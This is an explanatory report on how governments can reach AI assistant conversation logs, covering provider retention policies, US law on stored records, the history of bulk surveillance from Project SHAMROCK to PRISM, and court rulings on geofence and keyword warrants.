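# AI assistants as a means of state surveillance, and the risk of concentrated power

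## What AI assistants record and how governments can reach it

An AI assistant is a conversational service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alisa or Doubao, that answers questions in ordinary language. Newer versions can also act inside a user's email, browser and files. The companies mostly run these services on their own servers and keep a conversation log, a stored record of the user's prompts, the assistant's replies, uploaded files and saved memories. Police and intelligence agencies have always sought letters, telephone records and search histories, and conversation logs are another such record, often a more intimate one.

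ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 250 million of whom use its voice features, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product. The number of people is probably lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) traces this problem to OpenAI's own study. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

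### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man with a lump in his neck and two missed loan payments opens ChatGPT on his phone at midnight. He types that he is putting off seeing a doctor because of the bill, attaches a photograph of a letter from his lender, and asks what he should do.

The app encrypts his message on its way to the servers of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, so his phone network cannot read it. The servers decrypt it because the model needs readable text, and a provider can read that text too unless it has built hardware that shuts out its own staff (confidential computing). Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects his IP address (the number that identifies his internet connection), the time, the type of phone, device identifiers and his general location. It already has his name, contact details and date of birth from when he opened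 the account, and his payment details if he subscribes.

On the server, software combines his message with the earlier turns of the conversation and anything the assistant has saved about him, and the model uses all of this to write its reply. OpenAI stores the exchange under his account. If he has left the memory feature on, the system may also save a short note for later conversations, perhaps that he has debts and avoids doctors.

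Automated classifiers, programs that score text for signs of fraud, violence and other misuse, may check a user's conversation with an assistant. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content that users submit. Most conversations presumably get no further review, but a person may read some of them. OpenAI says on its help pages that authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models if the user has not opted out. Google also sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers, and disconnects the chats from the user's account before outside contractors see them.

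In the morning the man reconsiders and deletes the conversation. It disappears from his screen, and OpenAI promises to remove it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has already removed his identity from it for training or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

He never wrote that he was poor, uninsured or frightened, but anyone who reads the log will conclude that he was. Providers may store such inferences as well as the text. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a membership body of companies, academics and civil-society groups, in which the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy listed information inferred about users among the things AI companies may hold. OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, though it does estimate ages, and it records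 the advertising interests of users on its free and cheapest plans. Whether a provider stores inferences matters less than it might seem, because anyone who obtains the text can draw them again, with an accuracy that researchers have begun to measure.

### What memory and agents add

An assistant with memory has already put together part of the picture of the man's life that an investigator would otherwise have to assemble from months of separate chats. Google lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data Gemini generates, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may draw on sensitive information from past chats to tailor its answers. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) argues that memory turns a transcript into a profile over time, so one legal demand can reveal much more than it used to.

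Agents, the versions of an assistant that carry out tasks, add more kinds of data to the record. If the man connects his mailbox and asks for every message from his lender, the assistant has to read his mail, and OpenAI counts data from connected services as part of his content. Google says Gemini may process call and message logs, contacts, whatever is on the screen, the address and text of web pages open in Chrome, and screenshots that Gemini takes while it operates apps on an Android phone. When Gemini Spark, a trial agent, works through a browser on Google's servers, the data includes cookies that keep the user logged in to other sites.

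Much of this data is about people who never agreed to its collection. The man's mailbox contains emails from the lender's clerk. His sister's details are in his address book, which OpenAI uploads if he chooses to connect his contacts.

However, companies do not necessarily keep the data their assistants process. Google logs page content from Chrome only temporarily, and before it stores a location with a user's chats, it broadens the location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. According to Abdalla, O'Shaughnessy said that a government can get only what a company has retained and can link to a particular user. A company's decisions about what to store therefore determine much of what a court order can later produce.

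### How long the record lasts

Providers keep data for different lengths of time, and the exceptions tend to be longer than the standard periods. The table compares OpenAI's and Google's rules with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude.

| Provider and assistant | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Records that can stay longer |
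|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Removed within 30 days | Content or accounts banned for breaking the rules, and anything under a legal duty to retain: no fixed period |
| Google, Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |
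| Anthropic, Claude | The user can delete them at any time; no fixed limit | Deleted chats: removed from storage within 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Classifier scores on them: up to 7 years. Chats the user allows for training: up to 5 years, de-identified |

De-identification removes the link between a conversation and the user's account. This helps, but users can type or upload anything, so the conversation may still contain details that identify them, such as a photographed letter with their name at the top.

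Under US law, investigators can also ask a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's records while they prepare their paperwork. Christakis describes such requests as quietly overriding users' deletions. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, which took effect in January, provides for preservation for 90 days, with a 90-day extension. If a request reaches OpenAI a week after the man deletes his chat, the chat may well survive. He may not hear about the request, because OpenAI commits to telling users about preservation requests only "when circumstances warrant".

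### Content data, non-content data and three kinds of order

US law on stored records treats content data, which is what someone said, differently from non-content data, which is who said it, when and from where. The lump, the debt, the photograph and the assistant's advice are content. The man's name, card details, IP address and login times are non-content. Non-content data can still do serious damage, because an IP address is often enough to identify the person behind an anonymous account.

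The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out which legal order the government needs for each kind of record. A prosecutor or agency can often issue a subpoena, a written demand for records relevant to an investigation, without going to a judge first. To grant the court order that the Act provides, a judge must see specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal case. A warrant is harder to get because the judge must find probable cause, roughly a sound reason to expect that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what the police may search. OpenAI will release non-content data in response to any of the three but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. Its Irish subsidiary, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, asks Irish authorities to provide a judge-authorised order and directs most other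 governments to diplomatic channels.

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, provides protection beyond the statute. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, the U.S. Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court narrowed the doctrine by refusing, as it had in 2018, to apply it to records of where a person's phone has been.

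Conversation logs fall somewhere in between. In May 2026, shortly before that ruling, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether the Constitution protects them (*Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). If the Constitution does not, the warrant requirement for the man's words rests on a statute that Congress can amend and a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

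### Routes to the state

The most familiar route is a targeted demand for the records of a person or account that investigators have already identified. A judge approves any request for content, and the company checks the paperwork. OpenAI requires the request to identify the account unambiguously and state a time period. It tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. If a gag order prevented notice, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. Police sometimes get the records without going to the company. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers his passcode, and they found on his phone that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

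A reverse warrant starts from a behaviour, place or phrase and orders a company to identify whoever matches it. In September 2025 federal investigators in a child-exploitation case knew their suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. A judge also decides whether to issue a reverse warrant, and the main limit is again particularity, which in practice depends heavily on how unusual the prompt is. The Holmes prompt may well match only one account, but a question about the symptoms of early pregnancy would match a great many, so a warrant based on it seems unlikely to satisfy OpenAI's rule about unambiguous identification. OpenAI promises to notify users whose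 information a government demands, but people whose logs the company merely searches have no obvious way of finding out.

Bulk access gives governments the records of many people without individual suspicion of any of them. Intelligence agencies work under separate statutes, some of which let a court or minister approve a whole programme instead of each target, usually in secret. A provider that can export millions of conversations for private litigants could technically do the same for a government. In December 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the other side in a copyright suit, as Christakis recounts.

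AI companies sometimes report users to the police without any government request, after a classifier flags a conversation and an employee reads it. The company alone makes the decision, no judge reviews it beforehand, and the user may first learn of it when officers arrive. The Stored Communications Act restricts what the providers it covers may disclose voluntarily, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. OpenAI applies the same test when police ask for data without a court order, but in its looser privacy policy it reserves the right to share data with authorities, "in compliance with the law", if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. Outsiders can hardly check how companies use this discretion, because companies publish almost nothing about their criteria or error rates.

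Governments can also buy data. US agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. Such a purchase requires only money and a willing seller, and nobody notifies the people whose data is sold. Buying conversation logs looks mostly hypothetical at present. OpenAI states that it neither sells user data nor shares conversations with advertisers, and Google states that it does not sell personal information or use Gemini chats to show ads. However, companies revise these policies. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 policy was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners for ad targeting. Data is probably easier to buy from the outside apps that people connect to an assistant, since each app handles what it receives under its own terms.

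The last route is direct access, which requires no request. If a state owns the assistant, or the law obliges its operator to give standing access, officials decide for themselves when to use it, nobody has to tell the user, and the only limits are whatever courts and regulators the country has. Alisa and Doubao are made by companies, Yandex in Russia and ByteDance in China, so for them the question is what national law compels the operator to store and hand over.

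### A suspect and a population

Police who suspect that the man with the lump lied on a loan application might tell a judge why, get a warrant for one month of his conversations, and use them in a trial where his lawyer can challenge the whole procedure. An official with no crime in mind might instead ask for a list of everyone in the city who is in debt and angry at the government, and the man would be on it too. Unlike the police, the official would have searched the man's conversations without first giving a reason to look at him, and would single him out because of what they contained.

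Reverse warrants fall somewhere between the two, because they begin with a real crime but require a search through the records of people with no connection to it. The majority in *Chatrie* worried that with stored location data, the government need not choose in advance whom to follow, because everyone's movements have already been recorded. The same is true of conversation logs wherever providers keep them.

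Labour used to limit surveillance, because no agency could employ enough readers for a billion people's private conversations. A language model can read those conversations and sort the people who wrote them by illness, debt or political opinion, with errors, for the cost of the computing. The US chatbot cases that the Congressional Research Service describes all start from a suspected offence, and none involves this kind of profiling. But the same companies already hold both the stored text and the software to read it, so the remaining obstacles are legal limits, a provider's willingness to refuse, and the provider's deletion of data.

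## The history of bulk access to telephone, internet and search records

Governments have faced all of those obstacles before. Since 1945, US agencies seeking private messages or records in bulk have mostly gone to the companies that carried or stored them, and most of those companies have complied.

### Telegrams

During the Second World War, censorship laws let US military censors see every international telegram. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages, and in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies. The arrangement became Project SHAMROCK. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, took it over in 1952 and ran it until 1975. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report from a Senate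 inquiry led by Frank Church.

An official at ITT, the first company the Army approached, "very definitely and finally refused". The Army then went to Western Union, which agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT gave in, and RCA followed. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part because the interception looked illegal in peacetime, but the executives were willing to ignore that advice in return for a promise of protection. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, though he warned that he could not bind his successors. His office asked Congress to legalise the practice in 1948, then apparently let the bill die to avoid an open debate in the Senate.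 The companies last sought reassurance in 1949.

At first the NSA received microfilm and paper tape, which staff sorted by hand. They could recognise foreign governments' traffic by codes in the heading but had no practical way to sort telegrams by content, according to a statement made public by the Church Committee (1975). In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape, so a computer could pick out the telegrams of anyone on a "watch list". NSA couriers borrowed the tapes, copied them and returned them the same day. For some years they used a Manhattan office that the CIA had rented while posing as a television-tape company.

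Other agencies supplied the names on the NSA's watch lists. From 1967 these included people and groups in the antiwar and civil rights movements, and the federal drugs bureau later added 450 Americans. The bureau had found that it could not legally tap the New York phone booths where it suspected people of arranging drug deals, so it had the NSA monitor the international lines that carried the calls. It also had the NSA monitor calls from cities across the country. The NSA never obtained a warrant for the telegrams or the watch lists. In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies thought the NSA wanted only foreign traffic and apparently never asked what else it took. Western Union, which supplied much less than the other two, stopped in 1972 after its executives discovered the copying.

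The Defense Secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, and the NSA explained that the programme had lost its intelligence value and was more likely to be exposed. Newspapers printed parts of the story that summer. Church opened a hearing in October, transcribed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), by remarking that most Americans did not know the NSA's name. In November he publicly read out the committee's findings over the NSA's objections. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

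### Bank records and dialled numbers

SHAMROCK never had a settled legal basis. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* provided one for obtaining company records in general in April 1976, as the Church Committee's report was going to press. The case concerned a Georgia man whose rented warehouse caught fire, revealing a distillery and untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents served his two banks with subpoenas that a prosecutor's office had filled in without a judge. The banks showed the agents his microfilmed records and gave them copies of cheques and deposit slips without telling him.

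Seven justices held that Mitch Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in these papers. They reasoned that the papers were the banks' own business records, and that cheques are commercial instruments, not confidential communications. Miller had given the information to the banks voluntarily, so he took the risk that they would pass it on, even if he had assumed they would use it only for a limited purpose. The justices said it made no difference that a 1970 statute required banks to keep such records because investigators found them useful.

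The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to telephones in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A Baltimore woman was getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. At police request, and without a warrant, the telephone company attached a pen register, which records dialled numbers, to the line of a suspect, Michael Lee Smith. The device recorded a call to her number. The majority stressed that it picked up no conversation. They reasoned that callers know they must give the number to the company and that the company can record it, so they accept the risk that the police will get it. Smith argued that the company did not normally record local calls, but the majority answered that constitutional protection should not depend on a company's billing practices. On that reasoning, users of an AI provider that stores very little have no stronger constitutional claim than users of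 one that stores more.

Justice Stewart objected in dissent that a list of numbers could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Marshall argued that people cannot meaningfully accept a risk when their only alternative is to do without a telephone. He also pointed out that, under this theory, the government could set its own limits. For example, officials could announce that they would open random letters, and anyone who kept sending letters would have accepted the risk. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine for phone-location records in *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026).

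Congress responded to *Miller* sooner, by passing the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The privacy group EPIC explains in *Right to Financial Privacy Act* that the law generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and give them a chance to object before a bank hands over their records. A law-review article, *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978*, argues that this purely procedural protection was too weak.

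### Search queries, in court and in public

The first large dispute over search logs grew out of a civil lawsuit about pornography. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors harmful sexual material, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the law. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial in 2004, partly to find out whether filtering software would protect children just as well. The Justice Department then subpoenaed Google, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft for material to test the filters.

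The Justice Department wanted Google to hand over every web address in its search index and the text of every query users typed in June and July 2005, without names or computer addresses. Google refused, while the other three companies appear to have produced data. The demand became widely known in January 2006, when the department asked a federal court in San Jose to enforce it. The Associated Press report reproduced in TeachPrivacy's *Google Subpoena and Privacy Case* already described search databases as potential tools for government surveillance.

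During negotiations, the department cut its demand to a million addresses and one week of queries, and by the hearing in March it wanted 50,000 addresses and 5,000 queries. Google still objected, arguing that the work would take up to eight days of engineering time, that the data could expose trade secrets, and that users would search less if they thought Google was yielding to the government.

In *Gonzales v. Google, Inc* (2006), Judge James Ware of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Google to give the department the 50,000 addresses, at the department's expense and under confidentiality rules, but not the queries. He refused the queries on narrow grounds. The department would use both samples to build the same list of test websites, so the queries added little, and the harm to Google from lost trust outweighed their value. He also noted that Google's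 privacy policy had not promised to keep anonymous queries from the government.

Ware then raised the users' privacy on his own initiative. The department maintained that the text of a query alone identified nobody. Ware pointed out that people search for their own names and social security numbers, and he imagined a user's name followed by "third trimester abortion san jose". He also doubted that the department could keep its promise to use the queries only in this lawsuit if it came across one like "communist berkeley parade route protest war". A department spokesman had told *Newsweek* he assumed that anything alarming would go to the proper authorities. Ware did not decide these privacy questions, and he expressly left open how he would have ruled on the original demand. Wong (2006), a Google lawyer, called the order a clear victory for users. They did win, but the order gave future users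 very little law to rely on.

Less than five months later, a data release by AOL undermined the department's argument about anonymous queries. On about 31 July 2006, AOL posted three months of search logs on a public website for researchers. The files held 21 million queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but each account kept the same number throughout, so anyone could read a user's searches in order, with the date and time of each.

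*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) traced one of the numbered users in AOL's search log to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a nearby subdivision and several people named Arnold. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she recognised them as her own. Searches for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder made her seem ill, but Arnold said that she routinely looked up illnesses for her friends. An official who relied on the log without telephoning her would have identified her correctly but wrongly believed that she was ill.

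AOL normally kept each user's queries for one month, and the three-month set came from a separate system for its researchers. AOL removed the files after about a week, but by then other people had copied them, and some soon built websites for searching them.

### Email

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave email users much stronger protection. Investigators looking into Steven Warshak's mail-order business had obtained about 27,000 of his emails without a warrant. They first asked his email provider, NuVox, to save copies of his future messages, which it would otherwise have deleted once he downloaded them. They then collected the copies with a subpoena and a court order. Warshak found out more than a year after the first demand.

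The judges held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of email. They compared NuVox to a post office, where a sender can expect privacy even though a dishonest clerk could open the letter. *Miller*, they reasoned, involved simple business records, whereas email can contain confidential communications of any kind. Miller's bank also received the information for its own use, whereas NuVox was "an intermediary, not the intended recipient". The emails still stayed in evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act.

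Conversation logs reveal about as much as email, but it is harder to call an AI company an intermediary. When the man with the lump in his neck writes to ChatGPT, his message goes to OpenAI's own software rather than to a friend or doctor. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI is the recipient, as the bank was. The judges in *Warshak* also warned that users might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider declares that it will "audit, inspect, and monitor" their messages, and OpenAI reserves a right to monitor content. A defence lawyer, who could also quote *Warshak*, would reply that a deposit slip is very different from a private message about illness and debt.

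### The call records of nearly everyone

After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. From 2006 it did so under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The FISA court ordered certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The court renewed the order about every 90 days, as barnoldlaw's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) recounts.

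Government lawyers argued that the entire collection was relevant because analysts could not know in advance which records they would need. They also argued that, under *Smith*, callers had no constitutional interest in the numbers they dialled. No telephone company challenged an order before June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden made the programme public by leaking documents about it.

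The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search them from a "seed" number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was connected with terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. The analyst could then follow the chain of calls outward from the seed.

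In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board, which had access to classified briefings, found no case in which the records had "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation into a threat to the United States. According to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the five members supported the report's conclusions and two disagreed. The board's finding is good evidence about this programme but may not apply to others. The NSA searched from about 300 seed numbers in a year, whereas Britain's MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its bulk telephone records in 2015.

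A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the collection was unlawful, and Congress ended it weeks later with the USA Freedom Act. The companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to an approved target, including the call records of people the target had called. The number of records the NSA received still rose from 151 million in 2016 to 534 million in 2017, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposed the programme. The trade publication FCW reported that 11 targets produced 434 million records in 2018, some of them duplicates.

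The companies' data also contained errors, which led the NSA to collect records it had no right to. The agency deleted a large quantity of records in 2018, but the problems came back. In 2019 the Director of National Intelligence told senators that the NSA had suspended the programme and deleted the records. PCLOB found that the programme had cost more than $100 million over three years.

### PRISM and the Yahoo cases

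Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the contents of calls and emails when it reasonably believes that the target is a foreigner outside the United States (barnoldlaw, 2014). Each year the FISA court reviews the categories of intelligence that the government wants and its rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data. NSA analysts choose the targets themselves, without the court's approval of each one. The government then sends the provider an identifier, such as an email address, and the provider must hand over the messages sent to and from that identifier. When the provider is an internet company, this collection is called PRISM. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to a target.

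Snowden's documents revealed PRISM, an NSA programme that collected communications from US internet companies, in June 2013. One slide described collection directly from the companies' servers, but the companies denied giving the NSA such access. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later explained that the government sent the companies identifiers, such as email addresses, and required them to hand over the associated communications. The board judged surveillance under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, to be valuable, unlike the telephone programme. Section 702 surveillance had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and falls somewhere between targeted demands and bulk access. The government selects each target individually, but no judge reviews the selection.

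In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey government directives issued under an earlier version of this law, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment. The government threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day. The FISA court ordered Yahoo to comply in 2008, and a secret appeals court agreed, ruling that foreign-intelligence surveillance of people believed to be abroad did not require a warrant. The appeals court published a censored opinion in 2009 that did not name Yahoo, and most of the case stayed secret until the government released the court papers in 2014.

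In October 2016 the Reuters journalist Joseph Menn reported that Yahoo had built software the previous year to search all its customers' incoming mail for a particular string of characters, on the orders of US intelligence officials. Yahoo's security staff found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. *The New York Times* then reported that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam and child-abuse images, under a FISA court order. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and denied that such scanning existed on its systems. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. If they are right, a government had a company turn its safety filter into a search tool. AI companies run comparable classifiers on conversations, so a similar order for an AI assistant is technically plausible, though this is not evidence that anyone has issued one.

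A much smaller disclosure did more visible harm. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used a Yahoo account to send a website in New York his notes on an official order about press coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary. Chinese investigators demanded his account records, and Yahoo's Chinese operation supplied information that helped link the email to his newspaper's office. The investigators did not need bulk access, and they could make this link without the content of his emails. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. Reporters Without Borders revealed Yahoo's role in September 2005 by publishing the verdict, which listed the company's data among the evidence. Yahoo replied that it had to obey local law.

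### What made programmes grow or shrink

Most of these demands began in secret, and a company's refusal did not always expose them. Google and Yahoo both fought demands in court. The Justice Department had to pursue Google in an ordinary court, so newspapers reported the case immediately. Yahoo's case was heard in a secret court, and its users waited more than six years to see the papers. The public learned of the bulk collection under Section 215 only through a leak, and it took a Senate inquiry to establish what SHAMROCK had been.

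SHAMROCK also expanded from foreign governments' messages to those of American protesters. The demand on Google, by contrast, shrank from two months of queries to none, probably because the department had to explain what it would do with the data to a sceptical judge while Google argued against it. The judge, Ware, complained that the department's answers were vague. A judge alone does not seem to be enough to limit such access, since the FISA court approved the telephone programme for seven years while normally hearing only the government's side.

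Congress and the courts cut programmes back, most clearly in 2015. But SHAMROCK and the later telephone programme ended partly because the agencies no longer thought them worth the trouble. The agencies would probably have fought harder to keep programmes that worked well.

Governments could usually take only what companies had stored. RCA's magnetic tapes made it possible to search telegrams by name, and AOL's research copies held three times as much history as its ordinary logs. But governments can also make companies keep more. Congress required banks to keep their customers' records, and investigators had NuVox save emails it would have deleted. If the reports about Yahoo are accurate, deleting emails would not have protected its users, because the software searched their mail as it arrived.

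### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

We know about these programmes because somebody exposed them, mostly in a country with an independent press and a legislature that can demand documents. We cannot infer from them how many others stayed secret, whether any agency now has bulk access to conversation logs, or whether such access could free a government from its checks. The NSA spied on its government's critics for years, but the Senate eventually exposed it. In Shi Tao's case, a state punished one journalist, but that does not show that company records kept its rulers in power.

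PCLOB's finding about usefulness is also a poor guide to how useful conversation logs would be. The NSA was looking for a few terrorists in lists of phone numbers and call times. Someone searching conversation logs for debtors or government critics would be looking for far more people and could read the users' own words, although Arnold's searches show how easily those words can be misread.

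## Court rulings on geofence and keyword warrants

Judges have written far more about reverse warrants than about intelligence programmes, because police use these warrants in ordinary criminal cases, where defence lawyers can object. The important rulings so far concern phone locations or Google searches, not AI assistants. But the police in these cases, like the investigators with the Sherlock Holmes prompt, had a clue and needed to identify a person.

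### A bank robbery in three stages

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later, the local police had no other information about him.

The phone was the police's best lead. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, even when the owner wasn't using the phone. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. On 14 June a Virginia magistrate gave the police a geofence warrant, an order for data on every device inside a drawn area during a set time. The U.S. Supreme Court later described how the police and Google carried out the warrant, following a protocol that Google had worked out with law enforcement.

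In the first stage, the officers drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, covering about seven hectares, including the church. They asked for every device inside it between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour either side of the robbery. Google could not know which of its users had been in Midlothian, so its software had to check the records of everyone with Location History switched on. The Supreme Court put their number at over 500 million worldwide. The more precise figure of 592 million, often cited for this case, comes from a Fifth Circuit case about a different robbery. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that Google returned 209 location points from 19 accounts, without names.

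In the second stage, the officers were supposed to shorten the list and then obtain two hours of location data for the remaining users, inside or outside the circle. They first asked for all 19 users' extra location data and account details. The warrant did not prevent this, but Google insisted on a shorter list and the officers cut it to nine. The new data showed three of those nine people travelling to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital.

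In the third stage, Google gave the police names, email addresses and phone numbers for three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterward. The evidence he later tried to exclude may have included a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and his confession. He pleaded guilty on condition that he could still appeal over the location data, and a judge sentenced him to 141 months in prison.

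### How common the warrants became

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and more than 11,000 in 2020. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026), which supported the government in Chatrie's case, cites a TechCrunch report that by 2021 geofence warrants made up about a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received geofence warrants, but Google was the only company known to respond to them.

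Nobody seems to know how many of these warrants solved a crime, and at least one helped put the wrong man in jail. In December 2018 police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested a warehouse worker called Jorge Molina for murder. Data that Google supplied under a geofence warrant placed a phone signed in to his account near a shooting nine months earlier, but did not show who was carrying it. Police also had a video of the gunman firing from a white Honda Civic, the model Molina drove. He was released after nearly a week in jail, and police later arrested his mother's former boyfriend, who had sometimes used the car. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Molina sometimes signed in to his account on other people's phones, which may explain the match.

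Google then removed the database that made these warrants possible. In December 2023 it announced that it would keep Location History on users' own devices, and it finished the move in July 2025. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants for Location History because it no longer has the data. This engineering decision ended the practice at Google almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled on it. The change did not affect search queries, which Google still keeps on its servers for many users, or phone companies' records of which phones connected to which mast.

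### From Carpenter to a divided appeals court

The legal argument begins with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack stores, officers had obtained a known suspect's phone mast records without a warrant. One phone company had been ordered to produce seven days of them. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because a record of someone's movements reveals far more than deposit slips or dialled numbers. The other reason was that a phone produces the record automatically, so its owner does not really choose to share it, beyond choosing to carry a phone.

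The majority in *Carpenter* called the ruling narrow and did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of data, or for the records of every phone in one place. Geofence warrants raised both questions, and the lower courts disagreed on them.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went furthest in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a mail driver in Mississippi. The judges reasoned that Google had to search every account in its database when the police had no idea whom they were looking for. They concluded that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended orders that the Fourth Amendment was written to ban. Under that view, even a carefully drafted geofence warrant is unconstitutional. The court still upheld the robbers' convictions under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use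 evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid. Chatrie's lawyers noted in their *Reply Brief* (2025) that the Supreme Court declined to review *Smith* in November 2025.

Judges also disagreed in Chatrie's own case. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, then held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of his movements to Google. In April 2025 the full Fourth Circuit (2025) upheld the result in a single sentence, followed by well over a hundred pages of separate opinions. The judges split seven to seven on whether a search had taken place. Chief Judge Albert Diaz took no position on that question and voted on good faith alone, arguing that judges should not make grand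 constitutional pronouncements "merely because we can".

### Keyword warrants in Colorado and Pennsylvania

A keyword warrant orders a search company to identify who searched for particular words. It is more like a demand for users' prompts to an AI assistant than a geofence warrant is. The highest courts of two states have reached different conclusions about keyword warrants.

In August 2020, arsonists set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a family. Cameras had filmed three people in masks, but the police had no suspects. They guessed that the arsonists had looked up the address, so they sought a warrant for anyone who had searched for it on Google in the 15 days before the fire. Google rejected two versions before accepting one that did not ask for users' names at first. Google then returned 61 searches from eight accounts, which led the police to three teenagers, including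 Gavin Seymour.

The Colorado Supreme Court ruled on the warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023). It held that Seymour had a privacy interest in his search history under the state constitution, and that copying the history interfered with his possession of it. The majority thought the warrant was specific enough. They assumed, without deciding, that it lacked probable cause, because the police had no reason to suspect any particular account holder before the search. They let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith, and said they neither approved nor condemned keyword warrants in general. Justice Monica Márquez dissented and compared the technique to a general warrant.

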